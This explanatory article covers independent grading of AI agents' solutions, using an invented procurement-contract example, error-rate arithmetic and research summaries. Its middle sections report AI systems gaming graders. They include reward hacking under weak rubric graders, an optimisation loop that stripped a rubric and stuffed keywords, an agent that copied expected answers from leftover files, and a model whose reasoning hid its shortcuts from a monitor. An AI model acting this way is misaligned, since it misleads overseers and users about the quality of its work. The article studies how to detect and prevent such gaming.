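# Independent grading of AI-generated solutions by an assessor outside the system

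## What an independent grader is and what its grade is for

In independent grading, an assessor outside an AI system scores the solution that the system recommends to a user. The system is now often a team of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools. The assessor, either a person or another model, scores the solution against written criteria and reports the score only to the user. Because the system never receives the score, the score cannot change the solution. It gives a user who has to act on the system's advice a second opinion, and many such scores together measure how good the advice tends to be.

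Independent assessment is older than AI. Outside auditors examine the accounts that a company's managers have prepared and give the shareholders an opinion on them. A team that did not write the code verifies software that must not fail, such as flight software. Universities have a second examiner mark exam scripts, often without seeing the first examiner's mark. Some of these assessments lead to changes in the work. Auditors commonly ask for corrections before they sign, and verification teams report defects so that the developers will fix them. An exam script, however, stays as the candidate left it.

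Machines have long graded exams too. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), earlier programs scored short answers by how much their wording or meaning overlapped with other text, or with a classifier built for that one task. Language models can read free-form work and follow written criteria, and researchers have used them widely as graders since about 2023. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) credits the benchmark MT-Bench with formalizing the method. G-Eval followed, in which the grading model reasons step by step, and later came graders that run code, search the web and inspect files before they grade.

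*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how lists of criteria were used mainly to assess models up to 2023, but by 2025 and 2026 supplied rewards for training them. Chen, Han and colleagues write that evaluation signals are "no longer terminal outputs". An independent grade is deliberately a terminal output, so it is something of an exception in current practice.

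### One contract, from request to grade

This case and its figures are invented. A procurement manager has a three-year contract from a packaging supplier and wants to know whether to sign, renegotiate or refuse it. The manager sends the contract and the company's purchasing rules to a team of agents. One agent extracts the terms, another compares them with the purchasing rules, a third looks up what the company paid for packaging in earlier years, and a fourth writes the recommendation. Before the recommendation goes out, a checking agent confirms that every clause cited in it exists, and sends the draft back if one does not.

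All of these agents, including the checking agent, belong to the operational system, which consists of the agents, tools and checks that together produce the recommended solution. The recommended solution is the answer, plan or piece of work that the system gives the user. Here it is a two-page text advising the manager to sign.

An independent grader receives a copy of those two pages, along with the manager's request, the contract and the purchasing rules. The grader is a person or model that scores the recommended solution, takes no part in producing it and reports only to the user. It uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with a rule for combining the verdicts on them into a grade. One criterion is that the recommendation names every term in the contract that breaks the purchasing rules. This criterion is critical, which means that a solution that fails it fails overall,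 even if it meets all the others.

The purchasing rules require suppliers to accept liability for at least twelve months' fees. Clause 14 of the contract limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees, and the recommendation to sign does not mention this clause. The grader marks the criterion unmet, fails the solution and cites clause 14 as the reason. The manager now has both the unchanged recommendation and the failing grade, and the agents never learn that anyone graded their solution.

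| | Manager | Operational system | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, contract and purchasing rules | sees | sees | sees |
| Agents' notes and earlier drafts | does not see | sees | does not see |
| Recommended solution | sees | writes | sees |
| Rubric | sees | does not see | sees |
| Grade and reasons | sees | does not see | writes |

A grader passes a solution it judges acceptable under the rubric and fails one it judges unacceptable. Either verdict can be wrong. A false pass occurs when the grader accepts an unacceptable solution or counts an unmet criterion as met.

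AI developers use the word "grader" more broadly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". This covers a few lines of code that look for a word in the output. It also covers a checker inside the agent team, because the definition doesn't specify who receives the score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical study of language models as judges, lists three possible outputs of a grader: a result such as a score, an explanation of that result, and feedback suggesting improvements. In the contract case, the result and the explanation go to the manager, but suggestions to the agents would have no recipient.

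### Four uses of the same score

The verdict on clause 14 could go somewhere other than to the manager, and what the grade can be used for depends on where it goes.

A grade becomes a reward when it is sent to a training algorithm. The model under training writes several answers to the same task, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. HKU SPACE's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, which reproduces an account by Amazon staff, describes a real case similar to the invented one. The Amazon team worked with a partner in the legal industry to train its model Nova 2 Lite to comment on risks in contracts. A second language model, GPT OSS 120b, gave each comment three scores from 1 to 5, based on whether it quoted the contract and fitted the quoted passage, whether the reference guidelines supported it, and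 whether a reader could act on it. The three scores were then averaged.

After training, Nova 2 Lite scored 4.33 out of 5, ahead of every other model in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model judge gave this score too, counting only the best comment each model wrote on a sample. The score is good evidence that Nova 2 Lite learned to satisfy such judges, but weaker evidence of what a contract lawyer would think of the comments. A training reward shapes every answer the model gives afterwards, but it does not change an answer that a user already has.

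When agents receive the verdict while they are still working, it serves as feedback for revision. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a product that works this way. The user writes a rubric, the agent produces a file, and the platform starts a grader that checks the file against each criterion. If a criterion fails, the agent receives the grader's explanation, revises the file and resubmits it, for three rounds by default and twenty at most. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, this loop raised task success by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

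The grader in that product has its own context window, the text a model can take into account, so that the agent's choices do not influence it. A second guide from Anthropic describes it as an agent "whose only job is to check". It is still part of the operational system as defined above, because its comments help to produce the file. If such a grader had caught clause 14, the agents would have added a paragraph on liability and perhaps changed their advice to "renegotiate". The manager would have received a better document and never seen the first one.

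A third destination for the grade is a gate, which lets through only the solutions that pass, or a selector, which picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. Spiral, a writing agent from the company Every, works as a gate. As Anthropic describes it, subagents write drafts, a grader scores each one against Every's editorial principles and the user's voice, and the user receives only the drafts that score high enough. A gate can determine which text becomes the recommended solution without changing any of the sentences, so in the contract case the manager might have received a different recommendation or none at all.

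Gates can also stand between the agents of one team. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MASRubric*, check each message that an agent writes before other agents can read it. An auditing agent picks the relevant criteria from a bank distilled from the team's past failures and computes the share that the message satisfies:

satisfaction rate = 1 − (criteria violated ÷ criteria checked)

A message that violates two criteria out of five scores 0.6. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system sends the message to the other agents. Otherwise, it returns the message to its author with the reasons, and withholds it if it still falls short after the permitted rounds. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 1.59 points in one agent framework and 2.83 in another, and by 1.74 points on coding problems. The gains were modest but appeared in every setting the team tested.

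An independent grader scores a solution after the fact. The fourth use of a grade is as a report to the user, which is generally called non-operational review because the result is not used to produce, revise or select the solution. Of the four uses, only this one leaves the manager with the same recommendation they would have received without a grader. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, call their method auditing and require a verdict to change what is passed downstream "rather than merely scoring a message after the fact".

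*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same rubric whether or not the agent gets feedback. A grading agent in an isolated environment checks submitted work against the rubric, which the agent under test cannot see, and passes the work only if it satisfies every item. In one setting, the agent may submit once and gets no diagnostic feedback. In another, an agent that fails its first attempt gets feedback based on the rubric and may revise and submit once more. The grade measures what the agent did unaided unless the agent revises, in which case the rubric has helped shape the work.

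Commercial tools make it easy to move a grader from one use to another. LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, says that model judges in the company's evaluation product score finished outputs in batches. The same pattern can run while an agent is working, so that the agent revises its work until it meets every criterion or runs out of rounds. OpenAI's *Graders* covers graders for both evaluating a model and rewarding it in training. OpenAI is retiring these graders, however, and its *Deprecations* page says the evaluation platform is scheduled to close on 30 November 2026. Watcher, a product from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is closer to a pure report, since people review its grades in a viewer called the Analyzer. But customers can also retrieve the grades through a programming interface, and a customer who passes them to the agent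 turns the report into a comment. A buyer therefore has to find out where the grades go in their own installation.

### What a report buys, and what it cannot do

For a single solution, the report is a second opinion. The manager could have checked the whole contract against the purchasing rules, but the agents were supposed to save that work. If the grader fails the contract and gives a reason, the manager knows where to look and can check clause 14 in a few minutes. A pass gives some reassurance, but how much depends on how often the grader is wrong. Either grade is useful for this contract only if it arrives before the manager signs.

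Together, the grades on many solutions measure the system's performance. Suppose the company's contract experts and the grader each assess 200 of the agents' recommendations. The experts find 140 acceptable and 60 unacceptable. The grader passes 126 of the 140 acceptable ones, a sensitivity of 0.90, and fails 48 of the 60 unacceptable ones, a specificity of 0.80. The other 12 are false passes. The grader therefore passes 138 recommendations, or 69 per cent, against the experts' 70 per cent. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the 14 wrongful fails nearly offset the 12 false passes, but a company that knows both error rates can correct for them.

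The pass rate is evidence of how good the agents are only because the grades did not affect their work. If the same grader had blocked every recommendation it failed, the pass rate among those delivered to the manager would have been 100 per cent, however good or bad the agents were. Using the grader to provide a training reward or comments that prompt revision also distorts the measure, though less obviously, because it pushes the system towards whatever this particular grader accepts.

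A report doesn't stop any recommendation from reaching the manager. Used as a gate, the grader would have withheld 48 of the 60 unacceptable recommendations, along with 14 acceptable ones, and about 9 per cent of what reached the manager would have been unacceptable. With a report, all 200 arrive and 30 per cent of them are unacceptable. The report protects the manager only if they read the grades before signing. If they heed every fail, they are as well protected as they would have been with the gate, and they can still reconsider the 14 acceptable recommendations that the grader failed.

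The case for a gate is strong where users are likely to ignore grades, or where a single bad solution could do great damage. The company can build a gate into the operational system and keep a separate grader outside it. That grader assesses whatever comes through the gate, so its pass rate measures the combined performance of the agents and the gate.

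## Why the grade is kept from the system that produced the answer

A system that never sees its grades cannot adapt to the grader's mistakes, so the error rates a company has measured stay roughly accurate for similar work. Once the system sees its grades, they may rise because it has got better at the task or only because it has got better at passing this grader, and no one can tell which from the grades alone.

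### Testing candidates and training against the test

A thought experiment that circulated among AI safety researchers in March 2025 illustrates the difference with numbers. A developer has a list of ideas for training a model that reliably does what people want, but only 10 per cent of them produce such a model. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of good models pass and 90 per cent of bad models fail. A small change would let any failing bad model pass the test while leaving it just as bad.

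Suppose the developer trains 100 models, each from an idea drawn at random, and tests them only when they are finished. Ten are good and 90 are bad, and nine from each group pass, so half of the 18 passing models are good. A developer who discards every failure and tries new random ideas until a model passes will therefore end up with a good one 50 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the test.

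Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test. Training adjusts a model in small steps to lower the penalty, and every bad model is only a small step from passing. In the worst case, all the bad models learn to pass, and the chance that a passing model is good falls back to 10 per cent. Whether this happens depends on the path that training takes, not only on these numbers. But the 50 per cent figure is no longer justified, because it relied on bad models failing nine times out of ten.

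A published reply disputes the conclusion that developers should therefore never train against such a test. It starts from the rule for updating odds:

odds of good among passes = odds of good before the test × (pass rate of good ÷ pass rate of bad)

In the thought experiment, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds. For the invented contract agents, the odds are 70 to 30 and the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5. That gives 10.5 to 1, so about 91 per cent of the recommendations that pass are acceptable. Training against a test usually lowers the ratio, but it can also improve the odds before the test. If training raised the share of good models from 10 to 60 per cent but made the test worthless, 60 per cent of passing models would be good, up from 50 per cent.

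According to the reply, some tests are therefore more useful in training, especially early on, when a model is still too weak to get around them, while others are more useful held back from training. Cost also matters, because the thought experiment takes between five and six training runs on average to get one pass, and a developer who can afford only one or two cannot keep discarding failures. The original argument also treats each draw as independent, but ideas from the same group of researchers are likely to fail together.

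Training against a test may well be the better way to produce a good system, but both sides agree that the test is then a worse measure of that system. This point matters most for an independent grader, because anyone who wants to know how good the system is needs a test that played no part in making it.

### What training does to a grade

Experiments with rubric-based training show how large the effect can be. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward came from a grading model's verdicts on its criteria. In each field, the team trained the model once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and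 Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were never used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and the strong one on 92 per cent.

Every 25 training steps, the team checked the criteria that the training grader had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The true shares are probably higher, because a credit was not counted as wrong if even one panel member accepted it.

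Part of the rise could come from chance errors, which will account for more of whatever the grader newly credits as a model runs out of real improvements to make. But the answers also got worse on an outside measure, the medical benchmark HealthBench. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. The weak grader's scores were at or near their highest at the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained against the weak grader in medicine.

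The strong grader reduced the problem, but some wrong credits remained throughout. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred those of the untrained model, which suggests that the rubrics had gaps.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence on questions outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much to run, graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. At first both graders' scores rose. After about step 240 the stronger grader's score fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Leniency alone would not explain this divergence, because a merely lenient grader would overrate every version of the model by about the same amount.

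Their remedy is to hide a random 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric's criteria at each training step. Hidden criteria do not count towards the reward, so no single trick works every time. Late in training, the stronger grader's scores were up to 7 points higher with this method than without it on science questions, and up to 3 points higher in medicine. Even with half the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted.

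The kind of mistake a grader makes matters more than the number of mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, their model still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, against 76 per cent with correct rewards, though a different model collapsed at 30 per cent. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. Egashira and colleagues planted a fault in a grader that made it accept answers containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent under a sound grader. When the fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

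The contract company should therefore check whether its grader's 12 false passes have anything in common. Training the agents on the grades might do little harm if they don't. But if all 12 are confident recommendations that skip the liability clause, the agents could learn to write more of them, and the grader would then accept far more than 20 per cent of unacceptable work.

A penalty can also remove the evidence that a reviewer relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning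 during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning left out rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. Even so, someone monitoring this model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse.

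### Revision and selection without training

If a system reads the grader's comments and tries again, its output can drift towards what the grader favours within a single conversation, without any retraining.

In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. They began with 23 essays written by people. For five rounds, the judge scored each essay and commented on it, and the author revised it. Human annotators graded every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round.

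The team also ran an "offline" judge with the same model and rubric. It was given one essay at a time, and its scores had no influence on the revisions. Its scores were close to those of the human annotators. The offline judge is the closest this literature comes to an independent grader, but it was cut off from the conversation as well as from the author. The conversation seems to have mattered a great deal. When the author and the online judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant, even though the author still received the judge's comments. GPT-4 also inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did.

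Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested revision on a task with an exact answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into web-page code, graded its own output from 0 to 100, listed the errors and tried again, until it had produced eight versions of each table. A fixed formula then scored each version's similarity to the correct table from 0 to 1. The loop used neither the correct tables nor these similarity scores.

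On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. The loop made 42 per cent of the tables worse and 24 per cent better. On 272 tables from other kinds of document, the average barely changed. There were better versions among the eight, but the judge's scores were a poor guide to which ones they were. On the financial tables, the version with the highest score was on average worse than the first, however Kim broke ties. On the other tables, picking by score achieved 20 to 28 per cent of the possible gain. Stronger judges from OpenAI and Anthropic rescored a sample of 75 financial tables and were no better at picking versions.

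Kim also ran the loop with the judge's comments replaced by a general instruction to improve the table. In the 99 tables that both runs completed, the average loss was the same, so the judge's comments were not the main cause of the damage. Asking a model to rewrite something that was already right was enough to cause it. An instruction to preserve the table's structure made severe losses rarer. Such loops can still help when there is a lot to fix. In a check with other models on 100 tables, the model with the weakest first versions gained about 0.09.

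Kim's judge often gave two different versions of the same table exactly the same score, and did so for 49 per cent of pairs of financial tables. This result carries over to contracts, where a grader can be accurate on average over 200 different recommendations and still be unable to tell which of two drafts about the same contract is better. The contract company's sensitivity and specificity figures therefore don't justify using the grader to choose between drafts.

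*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the most varied collection of failures. It is a field report on loops that ran for months in production, mostly on contracts and compliance documents. In these loops, one model rewrites another's instructions, a grader scores the results, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring instructions.

In an early prototype, the loop revised the instructions for a grader of code quality. It compared the grader's ratings, from 1 to 5, with reference ratings that came partly from senior engineers. The rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the grader returned text with no ratings, and the software filled each gap with a 3. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the grader's scattered 4s and 5s had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the instructions that had lost their rubric.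 A human audit caught the mistake.

Another loop found that the grader favoured certain keywords in an agent's explanations, so it added standard phrases full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. In a third case, a software bug had marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. The loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions because ignoring missing tax clauses made the agent agree better with the faulty labels.

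The case closest to the invented one concerns an agent that analysed commercial contracts and scored 47 out of 47. It had copied the expected answers from files left in its workspace after earlier evaluations. In a clean environment without tools, the same agent scored 68.1 per cent. The perfect score revealed the cheating because one of the 47 cases had an expected answer that no honest analysis could produce.

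Wahi's figures come from single runs on small sets of cases, all with one family of models, and nobody outside can inspect the system. They give little indication of how often such failures happen, but they show several routes by which a grade can reach a system that was never meant to have it. To keep the grade from the agents, the contract company has to turn off any feedback setting and also keep the grader's verdicts, its rubric and the experts' assessments out of any folder, log or memory that the agents can read.

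### Trying again until the answer passes

A grade can also leak if it determines when the system stops trying. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 288 questions without images from mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. GPT-4 also graded the answers against recorded solutions. It solved 90 per cent with a plain prompt. The questions it failed were tried again with a series of more elaborate prompts, and the reported rate rose to 93, 95, 97 and finally 100 per cent. Since only failed questions were retried, the rate could not fall, and each retry was another chance for a wrong answer to be marked correct.

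Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT students, soon published a critique reporting that a significant portion of the test set was contaminated in a way that exposed answers to the model. The news site Wccftech also relayed Chowdhuri's finding that the program used the recorded correct answer to decide when to switch prompts. The students reran the plain-prompt experiment and, with help from volunteers, regraded 96 of the answers by hand. They judged about 58 per cent correct and 32 per cent incorrect, and counted the rest as mostly correct or invalid. These figures were provisional, but the gap between 58 and 90 per cent suggests that GPT-4 graded itself generously even before the retries began. One of the paper's authors withdrew it on 24 June, noting that the team had not received permission to release the data.

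An independent grader that reports only to the user can leak in the same way, because the user can send a failed case back to the system and have the new answer graded. Take an extreme version of the contract case. The agents always get 70 per cent of contracts right and never get the other 30 per cent right, however often they try. The grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before, and its errors are independent from one try to the next. If the manager resubmits each failure until it passes or until *n* tries are used up, then

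share of accepted answers that are right = 0.70 × (1 − 0.10ⁿ) ÷ [0.70 × (1 − 0.10ⁿ) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.80ⁿ)]

Here, 0.10 is the chance that the grader rejects a correct answer, and 0.80 is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The results for 1,000 contracts are as follows.

| Tries allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
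| 1 | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| 2 | 693 | 108 | 87% |
| 3 | 699 | 146 | 83% |
| 5 | 700 | 202 | 78% |
| 10 | 700 | 268 | 72% |

The second try might be worth allowing, since it recovers 63 right answers that the grader had wrongly failed, though it also passes 48 more wrong ones. The third recovers only about 6 and passes another 38 wrong ones. By the tenth try, the grader has accepted 968 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the manager learns hardly more from a pass than he already knew from the agents' 70 per cent success rate. All 968 carry the same passing grade, so a manager who doesn't count the tries will still think a pass is 91 per cent reliable.

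The result depends on the grader's errors being independent across tries. If the grader overlooks a missing liability clause because of how the contract is worded, it will probably overlook it again on the next try. If the grader always repeats its first verdict on a contract, resubmitting changes nothing and the share stays at 91 per cent. If the verdict is fixed for half the contracts and independent on each try for the other half, ten tries bring the share down to 80 per cent.

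Real graders seem to fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain some of it. Kim had a judge score the same output three times at its least random setting, and all three scores matched in only 68.6 per cent of cases. A score can change without crossing a pass mark, but a manager who resubmits an identical document may sometimes get a different verdict. Using a different grader for each try doesn't make the verdicts fully independent either. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

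Correlated errors offer less protection if the manager also passes on the grader's reasons. If the agents are told that clause 14 is missing, they may add it and correct their advice. That would be a real improvement, but the assumption that they never solve the hard 30 per cent would no longer hold. They may instead add a sentence that mentions clause 14 and still advise the manager to sign. If half of the wrong answers on the second try passed because the agents had written them to meet the grader's objection, 79 per cent of the accepted answers would be right after two tries, instead of 87 per cent.

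The safest rule is to count only the first grade and to treat a fail as a reason to read the contract or ask an expert. If the manager resubmits, the number of tries should stay attached to the grade. Resubmission is harmless only where false passes don't occur, as with a sound checker of formal proofs, which accepts only valid proofs regardless of the number of tries.

### What withholding costs, and a critic inside the system

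Withholding the grade from the system means losing gains like the one Anthropic measured for its revision loop. In the contract case, the grader catches 48 unacceptable recommendations, but the agents' recommendations don't improve as a result. Next month the agents will leave out a liability clause again, and the manager will have to sort it out by hand.

The company can recover much of the benefit by adding a separate critic to the operational system. The critic reads each draft, compares it with the purchasing rules and tells the agents what to fix. The independent grader stays outside the system, as it would with a gate. If the agents learn to satisfy the critic without doing better work, the critic's pass rate will rise while the grader's stays flat or falls. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues detected the problem this way, using one grader to supply the reward and keeping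 a stronger one separate.

The arrangement works only if the auditor is really held in reserve. PROCTOR, the system Wahi built in response to these failures, shows how easily an auditor can become a second critic. One model diagnoses failures and may not propose changes, another drafts new instructions but cannot apply them, and a third, the auditor, grades the drafts. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the drafts that pass. But when the auditor rejects a draft, its objections go back to the drafting model, which remembers them for up to three attempts. Wahi concedes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may have improved only in how well it satisfies the auditor.

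PROCTOR's records support that doubt. The system's automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes over about fifty rounds. The auditor had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate in the coordinating agent's repeat test, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

For the larger sets of cases, PROCTOR also holds back test cases that none of the three models ever sees and that yield only an overall pass rate. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Real improvement should produce similar gains on both groups, as it did here, although a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases means just two more passes.

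Even a bare pass rate leaks a little information if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose the contract company builds ten versions of its agents, each with a true pass rate of 69 per cent, and the independent grader scores 200 fresh recommendations from each. Chance will typically move each score about 3 points up or down, and the highest of the ten will typically be about 74 per cent. If the company picks the version with that score, it needs a new batch of grades to find out how good the version is.

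The company can still tell its developers about faults that its own experts have confirmed. For example, it can report that the agents overlook liability limits, which would be true under any competent grader. But the developers would mostly learn about this particular grader from a list of the wordings it passed and failed.

The reply to the thought experiment has some merit when a company can afford only one grader, because using the grader as a critic may improve the recommendations more than keeping it in reserve would. The company then has to measure quality another way, such as by having experts assess a random sample of what the agents deliver.

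## How separate the grader has to be

Withholding the grade stops the agents from adapting to the grader, but the grader can still be a poor check on their work. It may run on the same model as the agents and overlook the same clauses. The department that built the agents may have picked it because it was lenient, or someone may have altered the files it reads.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that the yes-or-no standard of auditor independence in accountants' professional codes is too coarse for AI systems. Their protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the system being audited, and who could have altered the evidence.

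| Grade | Control | Components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own team reviews its work | Same model family, prompts, tools and hosting | The agents' own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Partly separate, but with shared tools | Ordinary logs, which the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different vendor and tools | Signed records in a log that an outsider witnesses |
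| 3 | An assessor that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Models from several vendors, plus a fixed program for the decisive checks | Records from a computing environment that certifies which program produced them |

An operator can rewrite an ordinary log without leaving a trace. At evidence grade 2, an outsider keeps a short fingerprint computed from the log, and an edited log no longer matches it. The operator could still have written a false record in the first place. Grade 3 also rules that out, as long as the hardware is sound.

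Under the weakest-link rule, the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The evidence grade is likewise the grade of the weakest record that the verdict depends on. If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the components grade cannot exceed 1. A person who rechecks a decisive point shares none of these components with the agents, so the protocol gives that check grade 3, the same as the fixed program.

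A record that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. For example, a grader can't assess liability from an authentic copy of a contract that breaks off before the liability clause. One provider of verification services applied the protocol to its own records of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its copies might have been partial. Of those copies, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state separately what each important record covers.

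A log can also leave out whole cases. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a simple check, which is to calculate what share of the events that should be on record actually are. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because a number taken from the log itself would always give 100 per cent coverage. If the purchasing department knows that it submitted 200 contracts and the log contains 190 of them, coverage is 95 per cent.

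### Three graders for the contract case

Suppose the company's AI department runs the contract agents and considers three graders, all of them invented here.

The cheapest option is to ask the team's own checking agent for a final score. It runs on the same model as the other agents and reads the list of terms that the extraction agent wrote, not the contract. If the extraction agent left out clause 14, the checking agent cannot detect the omission. This set-up scores 0 each for control, components and evidence, or (0, 0, 0).

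Alternatively, the internal audit team could set up a second model as the grader. Internal audit and the AI department report to the same director. The grader belongs to the same model family as the agents, uses the same software to turn scanned contracts into text, and gets its files from the AI department's ordinary logs. This setup scores (1, 0, 1), so the overall grade is still 0, even though the company has added an audit team and a second model.

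The third option is an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and its own document software. The firm receives signed copies of the contract, the purchasing rules and the recommendation, and an outsider witnesses the log. The company pays the firm, so the grades are (2, 2, 2) and the overall grade is 2.

The control grade depends on whose work is being audited. If an outside vendor ran the agents, and the company hired the grader and had an enforceable right to the files, the control grade would rise to 3, because the vendor would neither choose nor pay the grader.

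### Why more graders of the same kind stop helping

The company may not be able to make up for a low components grade by adding more graders, because the graders could fail together. Reliability engineers have long known this problem from backup equipment, where two pumps on the same power supply both stop when the power fails. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the engineers' model to auditors.

Suppose several graders use the same document software and the same model. The software drops some annexes, which hides 4 per cent of faults from every grader. The model has a blind spot that independently hides 6.25 per cent. The chance that neither problem hides a given fault is 0.96 × 0.9375, or 0.90, so the chance *g* that at least one of them does is 0.10. When neither does, each grader still misses the fault with probability *q*, independently of the others. Therefore

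chance that all *k* graders miss a fault = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*ᵏ

As the company adds graders, *q*ᵏ shrinks towards zero but *g* stays the same, so the chance of a miss cannot fall below *g*.

In the running example, one grader misses 12 of the 60 unacceptable recommendations, or 20 per cent. With *g* at 0.10, *q* must be 1/9, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. The second column below shows how many of the 60 would get past every grader. The third shows the same number if the graders' misses were completely independent.

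| Graders | Shared components, *g* = 0.10 | Independent misses | Faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

One additional grader with independent misses would leave 2.4 faults undetected, fewer than any number of additional graders of the same kind would leave. These figures assume that the company fails a recommendation if any grader fails it. Under this rule, adding graders also means wrongly failing more of the 140 acceptable recommendations. A single grader wrongly fails 14, and three graders with independent errors would wrongly fail about 38. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model ignores such false alarms, so more auditing always appears better in it.

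Completely independent misses are also an ideal. In a well-known 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, different people wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs shared no code, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

The last column shows what this could mean for the contract graders. Here I assume that there is no shared component and that each fault has its own chance of being missed, with many easy faults and a few very hard ones. This spread of difficulty gives the same results as the second column for one grader and for two. The share of faults that all *k* graders miss is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4*k*), which keeps falling towards zero as graders are added.

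Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, objected that their figures for pairs of reviewers allow a floor of up to 4.6 per cent but fit a model with no floor just as well. The chance that nine reviewers all miss a fault is 0.94 per cent in the model with no floor, compared with 4.64 per cent in the model with the floor. Results from two graders cannot show which model is right. Adding a third grader could in principle, but in the contract case the models' predictions differ by only 1.5 faults out of 60, so the company would need many more faulty recommendations to distinguish between the models.

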